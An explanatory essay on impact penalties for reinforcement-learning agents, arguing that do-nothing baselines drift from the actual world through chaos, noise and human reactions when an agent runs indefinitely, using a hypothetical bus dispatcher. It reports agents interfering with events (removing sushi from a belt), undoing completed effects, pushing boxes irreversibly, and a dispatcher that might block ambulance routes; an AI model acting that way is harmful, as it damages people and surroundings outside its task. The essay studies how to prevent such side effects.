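# How do-nothing baselines drift away from the actual world when an AI agent runs indefinitely

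## Impact penalties, do-nothing baselines and agents that never stop

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how far the agent has changed the world. Designers use it in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent observes its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number (the reward), and learns over many rounds which actions earn the most reward. The designer writes the rule that sets the reward, and may leave out something that matters. Suppose a robot's reward depends only on how fast it crosses a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The robot will break the vase, because going around takes longer and breaking it doesn't lower the reward. Researchers call the broken vase a side effect, a change to the world that the task did not require.

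Designers can't list in advance everything an agent should avoid breaking, such as a vase. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) split the ideal reward into a task part and an environment part. They point out that designers more easily get the environment part wrong, because it has to cover everything that could happen outside the task. An impact penalty is a crude substitute for the environment part. It makes sense if people have already arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them, because a large change is then more likely to be a loss than a gain.

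Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, considered much more powerful systems. The goal "filter spam in this account" is compatible with shutting down the internet, and they wanted an AI that would filter a few more messages and otherwise leave things alone. They wrote its objective as $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ scores the task, $R$ measures impact and $\mu$ sets its weight. They capped $u$ but not $R$, so that no amount of success at the task could outweigh an enormous impact.

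### The penalty formula

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the penalty a step-by-step form. At each time step $t$ the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_t$ is the actual state of the world, $a_t$ is the agent's action and $r$ is the task reward. The baseline $s'_{t+1}$ is the state with which the designer compares the actual one. The deviation measure $d$ quantifies the difference between the two, and $\beta$ is the penalty per unit of deviation, in units of task reward.

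The agent is penalized for irreversible actions rather than forbidden from taking them, because a flat ban would save the vase but also stop a cooking robot from breaking eggs to make an omelette. A suitable $\beta$ makes the penalty large enough that the agent won't break the vase to save a few seconds, but small enough that it will still make the omelette. Finding that $\beta$ is mostly trial and error. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each test environment and kept the best. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a penalty of this kind and adjusts the weight while the agent runs.

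The deviation measure could simply count the variables on which two states disagree, but most of this literature compares what the agent could still do from each state:

- *Unreachability* is one minus the ease of getting from the actual state back to the baseline state. It hits its maximum at the first irreversible act, so a hundred broken vases cost no more than one.
- *Relative reachability* averages, over all possible states, how much harder each has become to reach from the actual state than from the baseline state. Here a hundred vases do cost more.
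- *Attainable utility*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compares how well the agent could score on a set of other reward functions, which may be random ones.

A designer can pair any of these measures with any baseline. For an agent that runs for a long time, the baseline needs more care than the measure, because the passage of time enters the formula through the baseline.

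### Three baselines

The notation $s_t^{(k)}$ means the state the world would be in at time $t$ if the agent had acted as it actually did up to time $k$ and then taken the no-op, the action that counts as doing nothing, at every step until $t$. Each of the three standard baselines can be defined in one line with this notation.

The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began:

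$$s'_t = s_0.$$

It fails in a changing world because the agent pays for changes it did not cause and so has a reason to stop them. Turner and colleagues note that even the moving hands of a clock can count against it. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world to show the consequence. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry human, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can do so in the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. With this baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility as the measure, the agent took the dish off the belt. The name for such behaviour is interference. (With plain unreachability the agent left the sushi alone, but only because nothing it did could restore the starting state, so the penalty stood at its maximum throughout.)

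The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now had the agent done nothing since the start:

$$s'_t = s_t^{(0)}.$$

In that world the human eats the sushi too, so the agent isn't penalized for letting it happen, and in the experiment it no longer interfered. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency*, their review of the field, that if chance plays a part in the world, $s_t^{(0)}$ is a random variable rather than a single state. The inaction baseline is also known to encourage offsetting, where the agent has a reason to undo the results of a finished task because it is still penalized for them.

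Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to remove that reason. It is the world as it would be now had the agent done nothing instead of its last action only:

$$s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}.$$

The penalty applies to each action once, when the agent takes it. Looking just one step ahead shows little of an action's later effects, so users of this baseline usually add an inaction rollout, a simulated future in which the agent does nothing from a given state on. They run one rollout from the actual state and one from the baseline state, then compare the two futures.

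The formulas differ in how much imagined history they contain. The starting-state baseline contains none, and the stepwise baseline contains a single step, not counting any rollout. The inaction baseline contains $t$ steps, one for every step the agent has been running, so its imagined history keeps growing for as long as the agent runs.

### Two meanings of doing nothing

Krakovna and colleagues define the no-op as an action with the same effect as turning the agent off for that time step. Doing nothing is then the policy of always taking the no-op. On a grid, this means standing still. Krakovna told AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, that doing nothing is usually well defined in toy environments but not so well defined in the real world. Naiff and Goel suggest that for some systems it could mean outputting an empty string.

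The no-op can also be harmful. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably ends in a crash. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) accepts this. It treats the baseline as what happens by default, good or bad, and uses it to filter out events that the agent did not cause. That reading is defensible, but it means the driving agent's effects are compared with those of a crash, so a minor side effect such as spilled coffee hardly counts.

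Armstrong and Levinstein use a different do-nothing baseline, the world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. If the designers are certain to switch it on, that world has probability zero, and standard probability theory does not define probabilities conditional on it. They therefore propose sending the start signal along a wire that passes through a noisy medium, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Call the signal's arrival $X$ and its failure to arrive $\neg X$. Both have positive probability, so the distributions $P(\text{world} \mid X)$ and $P(\text{world} \mid \neg X)$ are both defined, and impact is some measure of the difference between them. The designers can make the blockage as rare as they like, since a conditional probability does not depend on how likely the condition is.

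The wire leaves some problems unsolved, which Armstrong and Levinstein mention in footnotes. If the signal were blocked, the engineers would probably try again, so the world of $\neg X$ would soon contain a running AI unless the designers found a way to exclude the second attempt. Conditional probability also reflects what $X$ is evidence for, while a designer may care only about what $X$ causes.

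For a robot on a grid, the two meanings are equivalent. They differ when people know about the agent because, as Lindner and colleagues observe, its mere presence can influence the environment. Even an idle agent takes up a machine and part of someone's budget. For this reason, Armstrong and Levinstein would seal the AI in a box so that people can't see whether it is active, and any visible difference between the two worlds comes from its decisions. Under either meaning, though, the do-nothing world separates from the actual one at or near the start and continues separately for as long as the agent operates.

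### Episodic and continuing tasks

How long that is depends on the kind of task. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, divide tasks into episodic and continuing ones. An episodic task consists of separate runs, and the environment returns to an initial state after each one, as in a video game. In a continuing task, the interaction goes on and all rewards count. The paper's examples of continuing tasks include inventory management, content recommendation and investment portfolios, where the designer can neither control nor reset the environment. Some continuing tasks do contain resets, as when someone picks up a fallen robot. The continuing agents discussed here are never reset, and their task has no final step.

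Rewards that arrive forever can add up to infinity, so designers usually apply a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. A reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, which keeps the sum finite as long as the rewards are bounded. One can also read $\gamma$ as the probability that the process continues after each step, which gives it an expected length of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Turner and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.996$, which gives an expected length of 250 steps.

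The alternative to discounting is average reward, the long-run reward per step, in which a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. Naik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward*, builds learning methods for long-lived agents on it, and *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) calls discounting often ill-suited to tasks without natural episode boundaries. If the world returns to its starting state with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step, the average reward in this resetting world equals $1-\gamma$ times the discounted reward in the original one, a fact used in *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025). Discounting therefore amounts to averaging over a world that keeps restarting, although a continuing agent's world does not restart.

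Resets matter for the penalty because they remove any gap between the actual world and the do-nothing world. An episode lasted 20 steps in the vase experiment of Krakovna and colleagues, and at most 20 steps in the work of Turner and colleagues. The environment then returned to $s_0$, where the two worlds coincide.

In an episodic task the designer can even settle the whole bill with one comparison. Naiff and Goel describe a penalty that charges the agent at each step for the change in the gap,

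$$\gamma\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}) - d(s_t; s'_t).$$

When these penalties are discounted and summed over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel. Since the initial gap was zero, the sum is $\gamma^T d(s_T; s'_T)$, the discounted gap at the end. A continuing agent has no final step, and as $T$ grows without limit while $d$ stays bounded, this total goes to zero whatever the agent has done. The designer therefore has to penalize the existing gap at every step, against an inaction baseline that is one step older each time. The problem is worse under average reward, because any finite stretch of early steps contributes nothing to the average, so all the penalties that count are measured against a very old baseline.

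Resets also keep the world near its starting state. Wan and colleagues trained a simulated swimmer without resets, and the angle of its front tip drifted from 0 to about −50 radians within a million steps, reaching values the learner had never encountered. With occasional random resets, the swimmer stayed near its starting state and learned to swim reasonably well. Resets have also kept the world near its starting state in twenty-step tests of an impact penalty.

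### The bus dispatcher

For example, an agent might dispatch a city's buses. Once a minute it sees where the buses are and how many people are waiting, and it can hold a bus at a stop, send out an extra one or turn one back before the end of its line. It gets more reward when passengers spend less time waiting. The no-op sends no instruction, so drivers follow the fixed timetable the city used before it had the agent. Doing nothing is uneventful and safe here, unlike in the example of the car on the highway.

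The operator means to run the agent for years. At one decision a minute, a year is 525,600 decisions, so an expected horizon of one year requires a discount factor of about 0.999998. A factor that large is likely to cause problems in practice, because every algorithm that Wan and colleagues tested on continuing tasks did poorly with large discount factors.

The operator has good reason to add an impact penalty. The agent might cut the average wait by withdrawing buses from a quiet district until its shops close, or by parking spare vehicles where ambulances need to pass, and the reward for short waits covers neither. The starting-state baseline is the city on the Monday morning of the launch, so the agent is penalized for every snowfall and every new school since then. The inaction baseline is the city as it would be today if the timetable had run every minute since that Monday. The stepwise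 inaction baseline is the city as it would be now if the agent had left the timetable alone for only the last minute. If "doing nothing" means that the start signal never got through, the comparison city differs from all three, because the operator would have noticed the dead screen within the hour and either restarted the system or hired human dispatchers.

On the first afternoon, the inaction baseline works well. If the actual city has a jam outside the station and the timetable city has none, the agent's extra buses are probably the cause. But Turner and colleagues warn that as the agent acts, the current state "may increasingly differ from the inaction baseline", and they were writing about episodes of 20 steps. The dispatcher takes that many steps within half an hour. After three years and more than a million and a half decisions, how much of the difference between the two cities is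 the agent still responsible for, and what will it do to lower a penalty that counts the whole difference?

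## How the do-nothing world and the actual world drift apart

The city with the dispatcher and the city with the timetable start out identical. They first differ when the agent does anything other than the no-op, such as holding a bus at a stop for 40 seconds. That difference can fade, persist or grow, depending on which part of the city it reaches. Chance and human reactions then add more differences.

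### Disturbances that fade, persist or grow

Let $e(t)$ be the gap between the two worlds in one measurable quantity, such as how late a bus is. In the simplest case, every step multiplies the gap by the same positive number $c$:

$$e(t+1) = c \cdot e(t).$$

If $c$ is below 1, the system is contracting and the gap fades. The held bus reaches the end of its line 40 seconds late, but the timetable gives the driver a five-minute break there, so the bus leaves on time. If $c$ equals 1, the system is neutral and the gap persists. A scratch on a bus stays the same size, and a broken vase stays broken. If $c$ is above 1, the gap grows. On a busy line with no breaks, more people are waiting at each stop when a late bus arrives, so boarding takes longer and the bus falls further behind.

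Growth alone isn't chaos. Compound interest makes a debt grow exponentially, yet anyone can work out the debt years ahead. A chaotic system amplifies tiny differences while the system as a whole stays within bounds. Weather is the usual example: temperatures never run off to infinity, but two almost identical days can lead to quite different weather a few weeks later. As long as the gap is small, it grows on average as

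$$e(t) = e_0 \exp(\lambda t),$$

where $e_0$ is the initial gap and $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average growth rate of very small gaps. The exponent is negative in a contracting system, zero in a neutral one and positive in a chaotic one. A chaotic gap doubles every $\ln 2/\lambda$ units of time.

The gap stops growing once the two worlds differ as much as two unrelated histories of the same world would, for example the weather on 7 March in two different years. This is saturation. If $D$ is the size of the saturated gap, the time to reach it is

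$$t_{\text{sat}} = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln\frac{D}{e_0}.$$

This is an approximation, because real growth slows down as the gap approaches $D$.

Suppose that holding the bus creates a gap $10^{-10}$ the size of the saturated gap, and that the gap doubles every 2 days. It then saturates after 33 doublings, or about 66 days. Ten days before that, it is still only about 3% of its final size, so the comparison can look sound for eight weeks and then become useless by the tenth week. If the dispatcher's first action disturbed the city a thousand times less, saturation would come only ten doublings later, or about 20 days, because the time to saturation depends on the logarithm of the initial gap. These numbers are illustrative, but the operator wants to run the agent for years, and even a much slower doubling would saturate the gap early in that period.

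One exponent can't describe a whole city, though. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives very different values of the Lyapunov time, $1/\lambda$, for different systems. It is typically less than a second for chaos among neurons and unlikely to be below 100,000 years for the churning of the Earth's mantle. Some parts of the do-nothing world will therefore be useless for comparison within days, while others will remain usable for longer than any agent is likely to run.

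### Measured drift in weather models

Meteorologists have measured this kind of drift thoroughly because it limits their forecasts. In a twin experiment, they run a weather model several times from almost identical starting states and record how fast the runs separate.

Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, used a physics-based model called ICON for their reference runs. Its 2.5 km grid spacing was fine enough to represent the large storm clouds in which small disturbances grow fastest. The five runs started from states that differed by a thousandth of the uncertainty in today's forecasts. Selz and Craig measured the gap by the variance of the wind between runs, which grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. Growth then slowed, and after about 48 hours the variance was doubling roughly once a day. Because variance is a squared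 quantity, the difference in wind speed was doubling about every two days, the rate assumed for the buses.

The early burst comes from the clouds. Rising moist air amplifies tiny differences so quickly that within 6 to 12 hours the runs have clouds in different places. Those differences spread outwards, partly as waves, and then grow at the slower pace of large weather systems. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) likewise points out that an error's doubling time means little unless the scale is given. Early models of the large-scale atmosphere gave about 5 days, but the figure is a few minutes for structures the size of a thunderstorm.

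The meteorologist Edward Lorenz drew a stronger conclusion from this in 1969, using a simplified model of turbulence. Small structures change faster than large ones, so errors in them saturate sooner and then spill over into structures of the next size up. Suppose the last of these steps, to the largest weather systems, takes 5 days, and each step below it takes 0.6 times as long as the one above. The total is

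$$5\,(1 + 0.6 + 0.6^2 + \dots) = 12.5 \text{ days},$$

however many smaller scales one adds at the bottom. (The 5 and the 0.6 are illustrative too.) Starting with a smaller error only adds more of the very short steps.

The same idea fits into the growth formula if the growth rate rises as the gap shrinks, say as $\lambda(e) = a e^{-\beta}$ with $a$ and $\beta$ positive. The time to saturation is then

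$$t_{\text{sat}} = \frac{D^{\beta} - e_0^{\beta}}{a\beta}.$$

As $e_0$ goes to zero, this time approaches the finite limit $D^\beta/(a\beta)$, whereas the time in the purely exponential formula goes to infinity. *Scale-dependent Error Growth in Navier–Stokes Simulations* (2022) found power-law growth in simulations of the standard equations of fluid flow, and derived an upper limit on how far ahead a forecast could reach. If Lorenz is right, the calculation for the buses overestimates how much an agent can delay the drift by disturbing the world less. Once the first disturbance was tiny, making it a thousand times smaller would add hardly any time.

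Selz and Craig tested for such a limit directly. They started ICON, this time on a coarser grid, from ten different sizes of disturbance and ran it for 45 days each time. They counted a forecast as lost once the wind variance reached a quarter of its saturated value. Cutting the initial disturbance from 100% to 10% of today's forecast uncertainty steadily lengthened the forecasts, but further cuts helped less and less, and the forecasts never lasted beyond 12 or 13 days. Other estimates are of the same order. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) lists early calculations of 7, 10 and about 14 days. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) reports that the plateau in more recent twin experiments is 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

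Vonich and Hakim themselves dispute the two-week limit. Using the recorded weather of 2020, they worked backwards to find the starting states from which GraphCast, an AI weather model, would have forecast best. These states cut the error at ten days by an average of 86% over 732 start times. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. But the same starting states cut a different AI model's error by at most 21%, so much of the correction probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

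This result matters less for impact penalties than it seems to. Vonich and Hakim asked whether a better starting state exists, while drift concerns how fast two nearby states separate. Even in their best runs, errors doubled every 5.8 days and saturated around day 37. The dispatcher will run for years, so it matters little whether the weather in the two cities becomes unrelated after two weeks or five.

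A more serious doubt is whether holding a bus at a stop is enough to start the process. The twin experiments disturbed the atmosphere everywhere at once, while a held bus disturbs only the air around it. That disturbance has to reach a growing cloud before it can grow at the measured rates, and the experiments don't show how long this takes. But the dispatcher changes the movements of hundreds of vehicles every day, and only one of the resulting disturbances has to grow.

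### Shared and independent noise

Chance can separate the two worlds even if nothing amplifies a disturbance. Take the bus operator's cash balance $S$. Each minute the agent's decision changes it by $A(t)$, and luck (a burst tyre, a coach party paying full fare) changes it by a random amount $\varepsilon(t)$ with mean zero and variance $N$:

$$S(t+1) = S(t) + A(t) + \varepsilon(t).$$

Write $S'$ and $A'$ for the same quantities in the do-nothing world. If the same luck strikes both worlds, the random terms cancel and the gap after $t$ steps is the sum of the differences between the actions:

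$$S(t) - S'(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \big(A(k) - A'(k)\big).$$

If the designer simulates the do-nothing world with fresh random numbers, the noise doesn't cancel. Each step adds a separate random amount to each balance, so the random part of the gap has variance $2tN$ if these amounts are independent from one minute to the next.

Suppose luck typically moves the balance up or down by €20 a minute, so that $N = 400$, and the agent once spends €1,000 on an extra bus. With shared noise, the gap between the two worlds' balances stays at €1,000 from then on. With independent noise, the random part of the gap has a standard deviation of €1,000 after 21 hours and about €20,500 after a year. An agent that only ever took the no-op would face the same random gap and be penalized for it.

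A contracting system limits this effect without removing it. If each step multiplies the existing balance by a factor $c$ below 1 before adding noise of variance $N$, the variance of the gap between two independent runs levels off near $2N/(1-c^2)$, so the runs still differ even when the system is very stable.

It therefore looks obvious that the designer should hold the noise fixed. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, show what this involves. They write the world as a fixed function with a separate input for luck,

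$$x_{i+1} = f(x_i, a_i, u_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the state, $a_i$ the action and $u_i$ all the randomness at step $i$. Holding the noise fixed means putting the $u_i$ that actually occurred back into $f$ with a different action. Their example is a planet with three suns that move chaotically and bring lethal heat without warning. Someone who took shelter a day too late can ask whether going a day earlier would have helped, given how the suns in fact moved. Nobody needs to predict the suns to answer that.

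The data don't determine the function $f$, so the designer has to choose it. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves this with a small example. Suppose the outcome of the agent's action is a random number $U$, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome of the no-op in the same circumstances might be $U$ again, or it might be $1-U$. Either way, the no-op's outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the designer can't distinguish the two cases from records of what happened after each action, however many there are. Yet the gap between the action's outcome and the no-op's is always zero in the first case and averages one half in the second.

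Kim and colleagues acknowledge that several functions $f$ can fit the same process. Any of them works for their purpose, which is to reduce the noise in an agent's training without biasing it. But an impact penalty is based on the gap between the do-nothing world and the actual world, so a designer who picks a different $f$ penalizes the agent differently for the same behaviour.

The designer also has to find out what $u_i$ was. In a simulator, the designer can save the random numbers and reuse them. In the real world, the designer has to infer the luck from its results, and part of it may leave no trace. *Counterfactual World Models* offers a shortcut for physical systems, which is to add the difference between the model's predictions for the two actions to the outcome that occurred. If an unseen current pushed a boat 3 metres off course on one heading, the method assumes about the same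 push on another heading. On four simulated systems, this raised the share of variance explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. The error shrinks quickly as the time step gets shorter, but the method can fail when objects collide or when the disturbance scales the action, as a worn motor does.

Those results are for short steps from a common state, but the inaction baseline needs a million and a half steps in a row. Over that many steps, even the meaning of "the same noise" becomes unclear. Suppose a passenger drops a bag in the door of the 8:14 bus and delays it by 20 seconds. In the timetable city, she caught the 8:09. We can't tell from the record whether she drops the bag there too and delays a different bus. Simulations have the same problem. If one run uses a single extra random number, every later number can end up attached to a different event. Giving each event its own supply of random numbers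 helps only while the same events occur in both runs.

The boat has a mild form of this problem. If the current varies from place to place, a boat on a different heading soon enters different water, and the push recorded on the first course no longer applies. The planet with three suns doesn't have this problem, because taking shelter doesn't move a sun. Kim and colleagues prove that their approach has an advantage if, among other conditions, luck affects the outcome much more than the action does when luck is held fixed. After saturation, the accumulated effect of the agent's actions is as large as the difference between two unrelated histories, so the proof no longer guarantees an advantage.

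Using the same random noise in both worlds removes the differences that independent noise would have added, but a chaotic system still amplifies the difference that the agent made.

### People and institutions

Human lives amplify small differences in timing. Naiff and Goel give the example of someone lifting a finger. The movement affects the weather, which delays a conception by a few seconds, so a child with different genes is born, whose life changes the future in countless other ways. They add that this is a problem for moral philosophy as well as for impact penalties.

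The bus dispatcher would make the two worlds diverge even if it had no effect on the weather. When it holds a bus for 40 seconds, everyone on board gets home 40 seconds later. One passenger meets a neighbour she would have missed, and another steps off the kerb just behind a speeding car instead of in front of it. A few seconds are enough to change which of many millions of sperm cells reaches an egg, so after a year or two many of the babies in the city with the dispatcher are probably different people from the babies in the city where buses follow the timetable. The gap doesn't close, because even though the two sets of children will go to the same schools, they will have different friends and eventually different children of their own.

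The evidence for this drift comes from reasoning, since nobody can run a real city twice. AI Impacts argues that parts of the human brain behave chaotically, and that chaos probably also occurs in markets and food webs and perhaps in traffic, but it qualifies all of these claims. Recordings of whole-brain activity are unpredictable, but it is usually hard to tell whether the cause is chaos or noise. City planners try to keep traffic out of its chaotic states. Much human behaviour also remains predictable, which would be hard to explain if every small difference were amplified.

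Institutions can absorb a disturbance or magnify it. The school holidays begin on the same date in both cities, regardless of who missed a bus that morning. But suppose the operator loses a line if the average wait over a year exceeds 10 minutes. If the average is 9.99 minutes in one city and 10.01 in the other, different companies will end up running the line, with different drivers and fares. Elections and hiring decisions also turn a narrow margin into a clear result.

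People also react to the agent's inactivity, so the gap between the two worlds can start large. The operator would soon replace a dispatcher that only ever took the no-op, or one whose start signal never arrived. A realistic simulation of the timetable city therefore soon becomes a simulation of a city run by somebody else.

The designer can include the operator's reaction in the simulation or leave it out, and both choices cause problems. If the simulation includes the reaction, the agent is penalized for every difference between its own work and that of its likely replacement. A better replacement can raise or lower the penalty for reasons unrelated to side effects, and the baseline depends on a guess about what the operator would have bought. If the simulation leaves the reaction out, the old timetable stays in force, but only because the simulated operator tolerates a useless system for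 three years. The designer must then decide which other reactions to leave out. For example, passengers who got tired of the old timetable might have bought cars, and the council might have widened a road for them.

Unlike chaotic drift, this kind of drift is partly foreseeable. Anyone can predict that the timetable city's operator would have done something about a dead screen, even though nobody can say which babies the city would have had. Better prediction would make the simulated replacement more accurate, but it would not bring the baseline any closer to a world without a dispatcher.

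### Drift in a learned world model

The agent can't observe the timetable city, so it has to calculate what that city would be like with a world model, a program that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Designers usually train such models on data. Weather forecasting again provides the best evidence of how they behave, because physics-based models give an independent estimate of how fast a disturbance should grow.

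In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) tested Pangu-Weather, an AI model trained on 39 years of weather records. They introduced the same tiny disturbances, a thousandth the size of today's forecast uncertainty, into Pangu-Weather and the ICON weather model. After 72 hours, the wind variance in Pangu-Weather had grown to about 3 times its starting value, which was five orders of magnitude lower than in ICON. When the disturbances were as large as real forecasting errors, the two models roughly agreed. So a model can forecast well and still fail to reproduce almost all of the early growth of a small disturbance.

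In their 2026 study, Selz and Craig extended the test to six AI models, and none reproduced the growth in a physically consistent way. Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a much larger model, showed no early burst. Several others did, but it came from the coarse rounding of numbers on graphics processors, which produced errors larger than the disturbance under test. In two of the models, the burst disappeared completely when Selz and Craig ran them on ordinary processors. They note that graphics processors can also give slightly different results on repeated runs from identical starting states. An agent that compared two such runs could find a difference between them even if it did nothing in both.

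Some newer weather models produce a range of forecasts by drawing random numbers as they run. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) ran four of these models, with 50 forecasts from each. The forecasts spread apart at a realistic rate at the scale of large weather systems, but the models reproduced the fast early growth at small scales poorly. In one model, the spread at around 400 km began more than ten times too small and stayed too small. If an impact penalty uses a model like this, its designer again has to choose between shared and independent noise, because two runs with different random numbers begin to separate at once, whatever the agent did.

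Researchers disagree about why the growth is missing. Selz and Craig blame the training data, which are estimates of past weather with errors far larger than the disturbances in their tests, and to some extent the training objective, which rewards a model for predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, propose a more general cause, which is that training data leave out small, fast processes. They trained 12 networks with the same design and training objective on a simple chaotic system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, missed the rapid growth, while networks trained on the full data reproduced something close to it. Since all 12 had the same objective, it can't be the main cause, at least in this system.

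The networks with complete data were also worse at forecasting the slow variables, by a factor of about 7. Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. Its version with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version with 1-hour steps came closer to realistic growth but made useful forecasts for only 2 days. A designer who picks the world model with the best forecasts will therefore tend to pick one that understates the drift.

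In the simple system, the network with the least complete data gave a Lyapunov exponent for the slow variables that was about 8 times too small. If the same factor applied to the bus example, saturation would take about 530 days instead of 66, and after a year of simulated operation the gap would still be less than a thousandth of its final size. A designer who tested the penalty only inside the model could easily conclude that drift was not a problem.

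That conclusion would not hold in deployment, because the penalty compares a simulated baseline with the actual city, which the agent observes. Even a very good model's simulated weather will diverge from the real weather within a couple of weeks. A simulation of the timetable city that runs from launch day will have snow on days when the actual city has sunshine, so the two will differ even if the agent never sends an instruction.

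The obvious fix is to copy the observed weather into the simulated city every day, much as Kim and colleagues reuse the observed motion of the suns. This assumes that the dispatcher has no effect on the weather, which is probably not strictly true but does little harm, because nobody wants to hold the dispatcher responsible for the weather. The designer can't do the same with the passengers, the traffic or the shops in the quiet district. Copying those from the actual city would also copy any damage the agent had done to them, and the penalty would no longer cover it.

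## How the gap rewards inaction and the undoing of effects

If the designer simulates the timetable city perfectly and with the same random events, the two cities stay identical until the dispatcher acts, so it can keep its penalty at zero by never sending an instruction. But if it holds a single bus for 40 seconds, the gap saturates after about 66 days, on the illustrative figures above, and the dispatcher incurs a penalty for it every minute from then on.

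### The price of the first action

Let $D$ be the size of the saturated gap and $T$ the number of steps it takes to develop. Ignoring the small penalties before saturation, the first action costs the agent

$$\beta D\,\frac{\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}$$

in discounted penalties. With an expected horizon of one year, the 66-day delay lowers this price by only about 17%. Now suppose the agent holds a second bus a day later, and the two disturbances push the city in the same direction. Saturation comes about a day and a half sooner, which adds roughly 0.4% to the bill. After saturation, holding another bus adds nothing on average.

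As a result, $\beta$ controls little beyond whether the agent acts at all. Suppose the agent's work earns $g$ more reward per minute than the timetable would. In the long run, acting is worth $g - \beta D$ per minute, and the no-op is worth zero. If $\beta$ is above $g/D$, the agent never acts. If $\beta$ is below $g/D$, the agent acts, but the penalty is $\beta D$ whatever it does next, so it no longer affects which action the agent chooses. Lindner and colleagues describe the same dilemma for environments that are very sensitive to the agent's actions. The agent does nothing unless the penalty's weight is small, but with a small weight the penalty can't separate harmful side effects from chaotic changes.

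A grid-world test by Krakovna and colleagues shows how an agent behaves once its penalty can't rise any further. A box stood between the agent and its goal. The agent could push the box down into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right, where it could still be moved. Neither push was strictly reversible, because the agent ended up on the other side of the box. The unreachability measure therefore reached its maximum either way, and the agent pushed the box into the corner under every baseline, as it did with no penalty.

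In a later puzzle with boxes and coins, from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent extra reward while it could still return to the starting state. Coins vanish when collected, so the agent could no longer return after taking the first one, and it pushed boxes against walls to save time. It left every box stuck in both the two-box and three-box versions, as did an agent without the extra reward.

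In both tests, a single irreversible act incurred the whole penalty, so further damage added nothing to it. A drifting baseline eventually has the same effect, even when the measure distinguishes one broken vase from a hundred.

### Harms outside the normal range, and the choice of β

Saturation doesn't hide every harm, because $D$ is the usual gap between two unrelated histories, and an agent can do things that no ordinary history contains. Suppose the number of open shops in the quiet district would vary between 35 and 50 from one history to another. That variation would hide the loss of three shops, but a measure that can rise above $D$ will still register the loss of all of them.

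Whether this is enough depends on how much the harm earns. Suppose that parking spare buses where ambulances need to pass brings the dispatcher an extra reward of $q$ a minute and raises the gap from $D$ to $D + h$. The agent will do its job and also keep the ambulance route clear only if

$$\frac{q}{h} < \beta < \frac{g}{D}.$$

The lower limit makes the harmful parking unprofitable, and the upper limit keeps the job as a whole worth doing. With $g = 2$, $D = 0.8$, $q = 0.1$ and $h = 0.05$, the weight $\beta$ has to lie between 2 and 2.5. The eight values that Krakovna and colleagues tried included 1 and 3 but nothing between them, so a designer choosing from the same list would get either a dispatcher that blocks ambulances or one that never changes the timetable. If the parking earned 0.2 a minute instead, no value would work, because $\beta$ would have to be both above 4 and below 2.5.

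The numbers are invented, but Lindner and colleagues warn more generally that the range of useful weights can be very small, so a designer who starts with a high weight and lowers it in fixed steps may jump straight from an inactive agent to an unsafe one. They also interpret the weight as the value needed to make the agent respect a limit on $d$. Drift undermines this interpretation too, because only an agent that always takes the no-op can respect a limit below $D$ in the long run, while nearly any ordinary behaviour respects a limit above $D$.

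Experimenters have chosen the weight using information and repeated trials that an operator would lack. Krakovna and colleagues scored each weight with a performance function, hidden from the agent, that represented what the designer wanted, and they trained the agent for 10,000 episodes at a time. The bus operator has only one city and one run. An operator who could write down such a performance function could also use it as the reward. In their 2020 work, Krakovna and colleagues used a rule that requires less knowledge, taking the highest weight that still let the agent complete its task. For the dispatcher, this rule gives a weight just under 2.5, which is high enough to stop the parking that earns 0.1 a minute but not the parking that earns 0.2.

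Automatic tuning has the same limit. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the fixed weight with one that the system keeps recalibrating, and offers formal guarantees on how often violations occur. This can spare the designer the search for a narrow range of good weights, but it can't create such a range where the penalty is the same for harmful and harmless actions. In that case, adjusting the weight can probably reduce violations only by making the agent do less overall.

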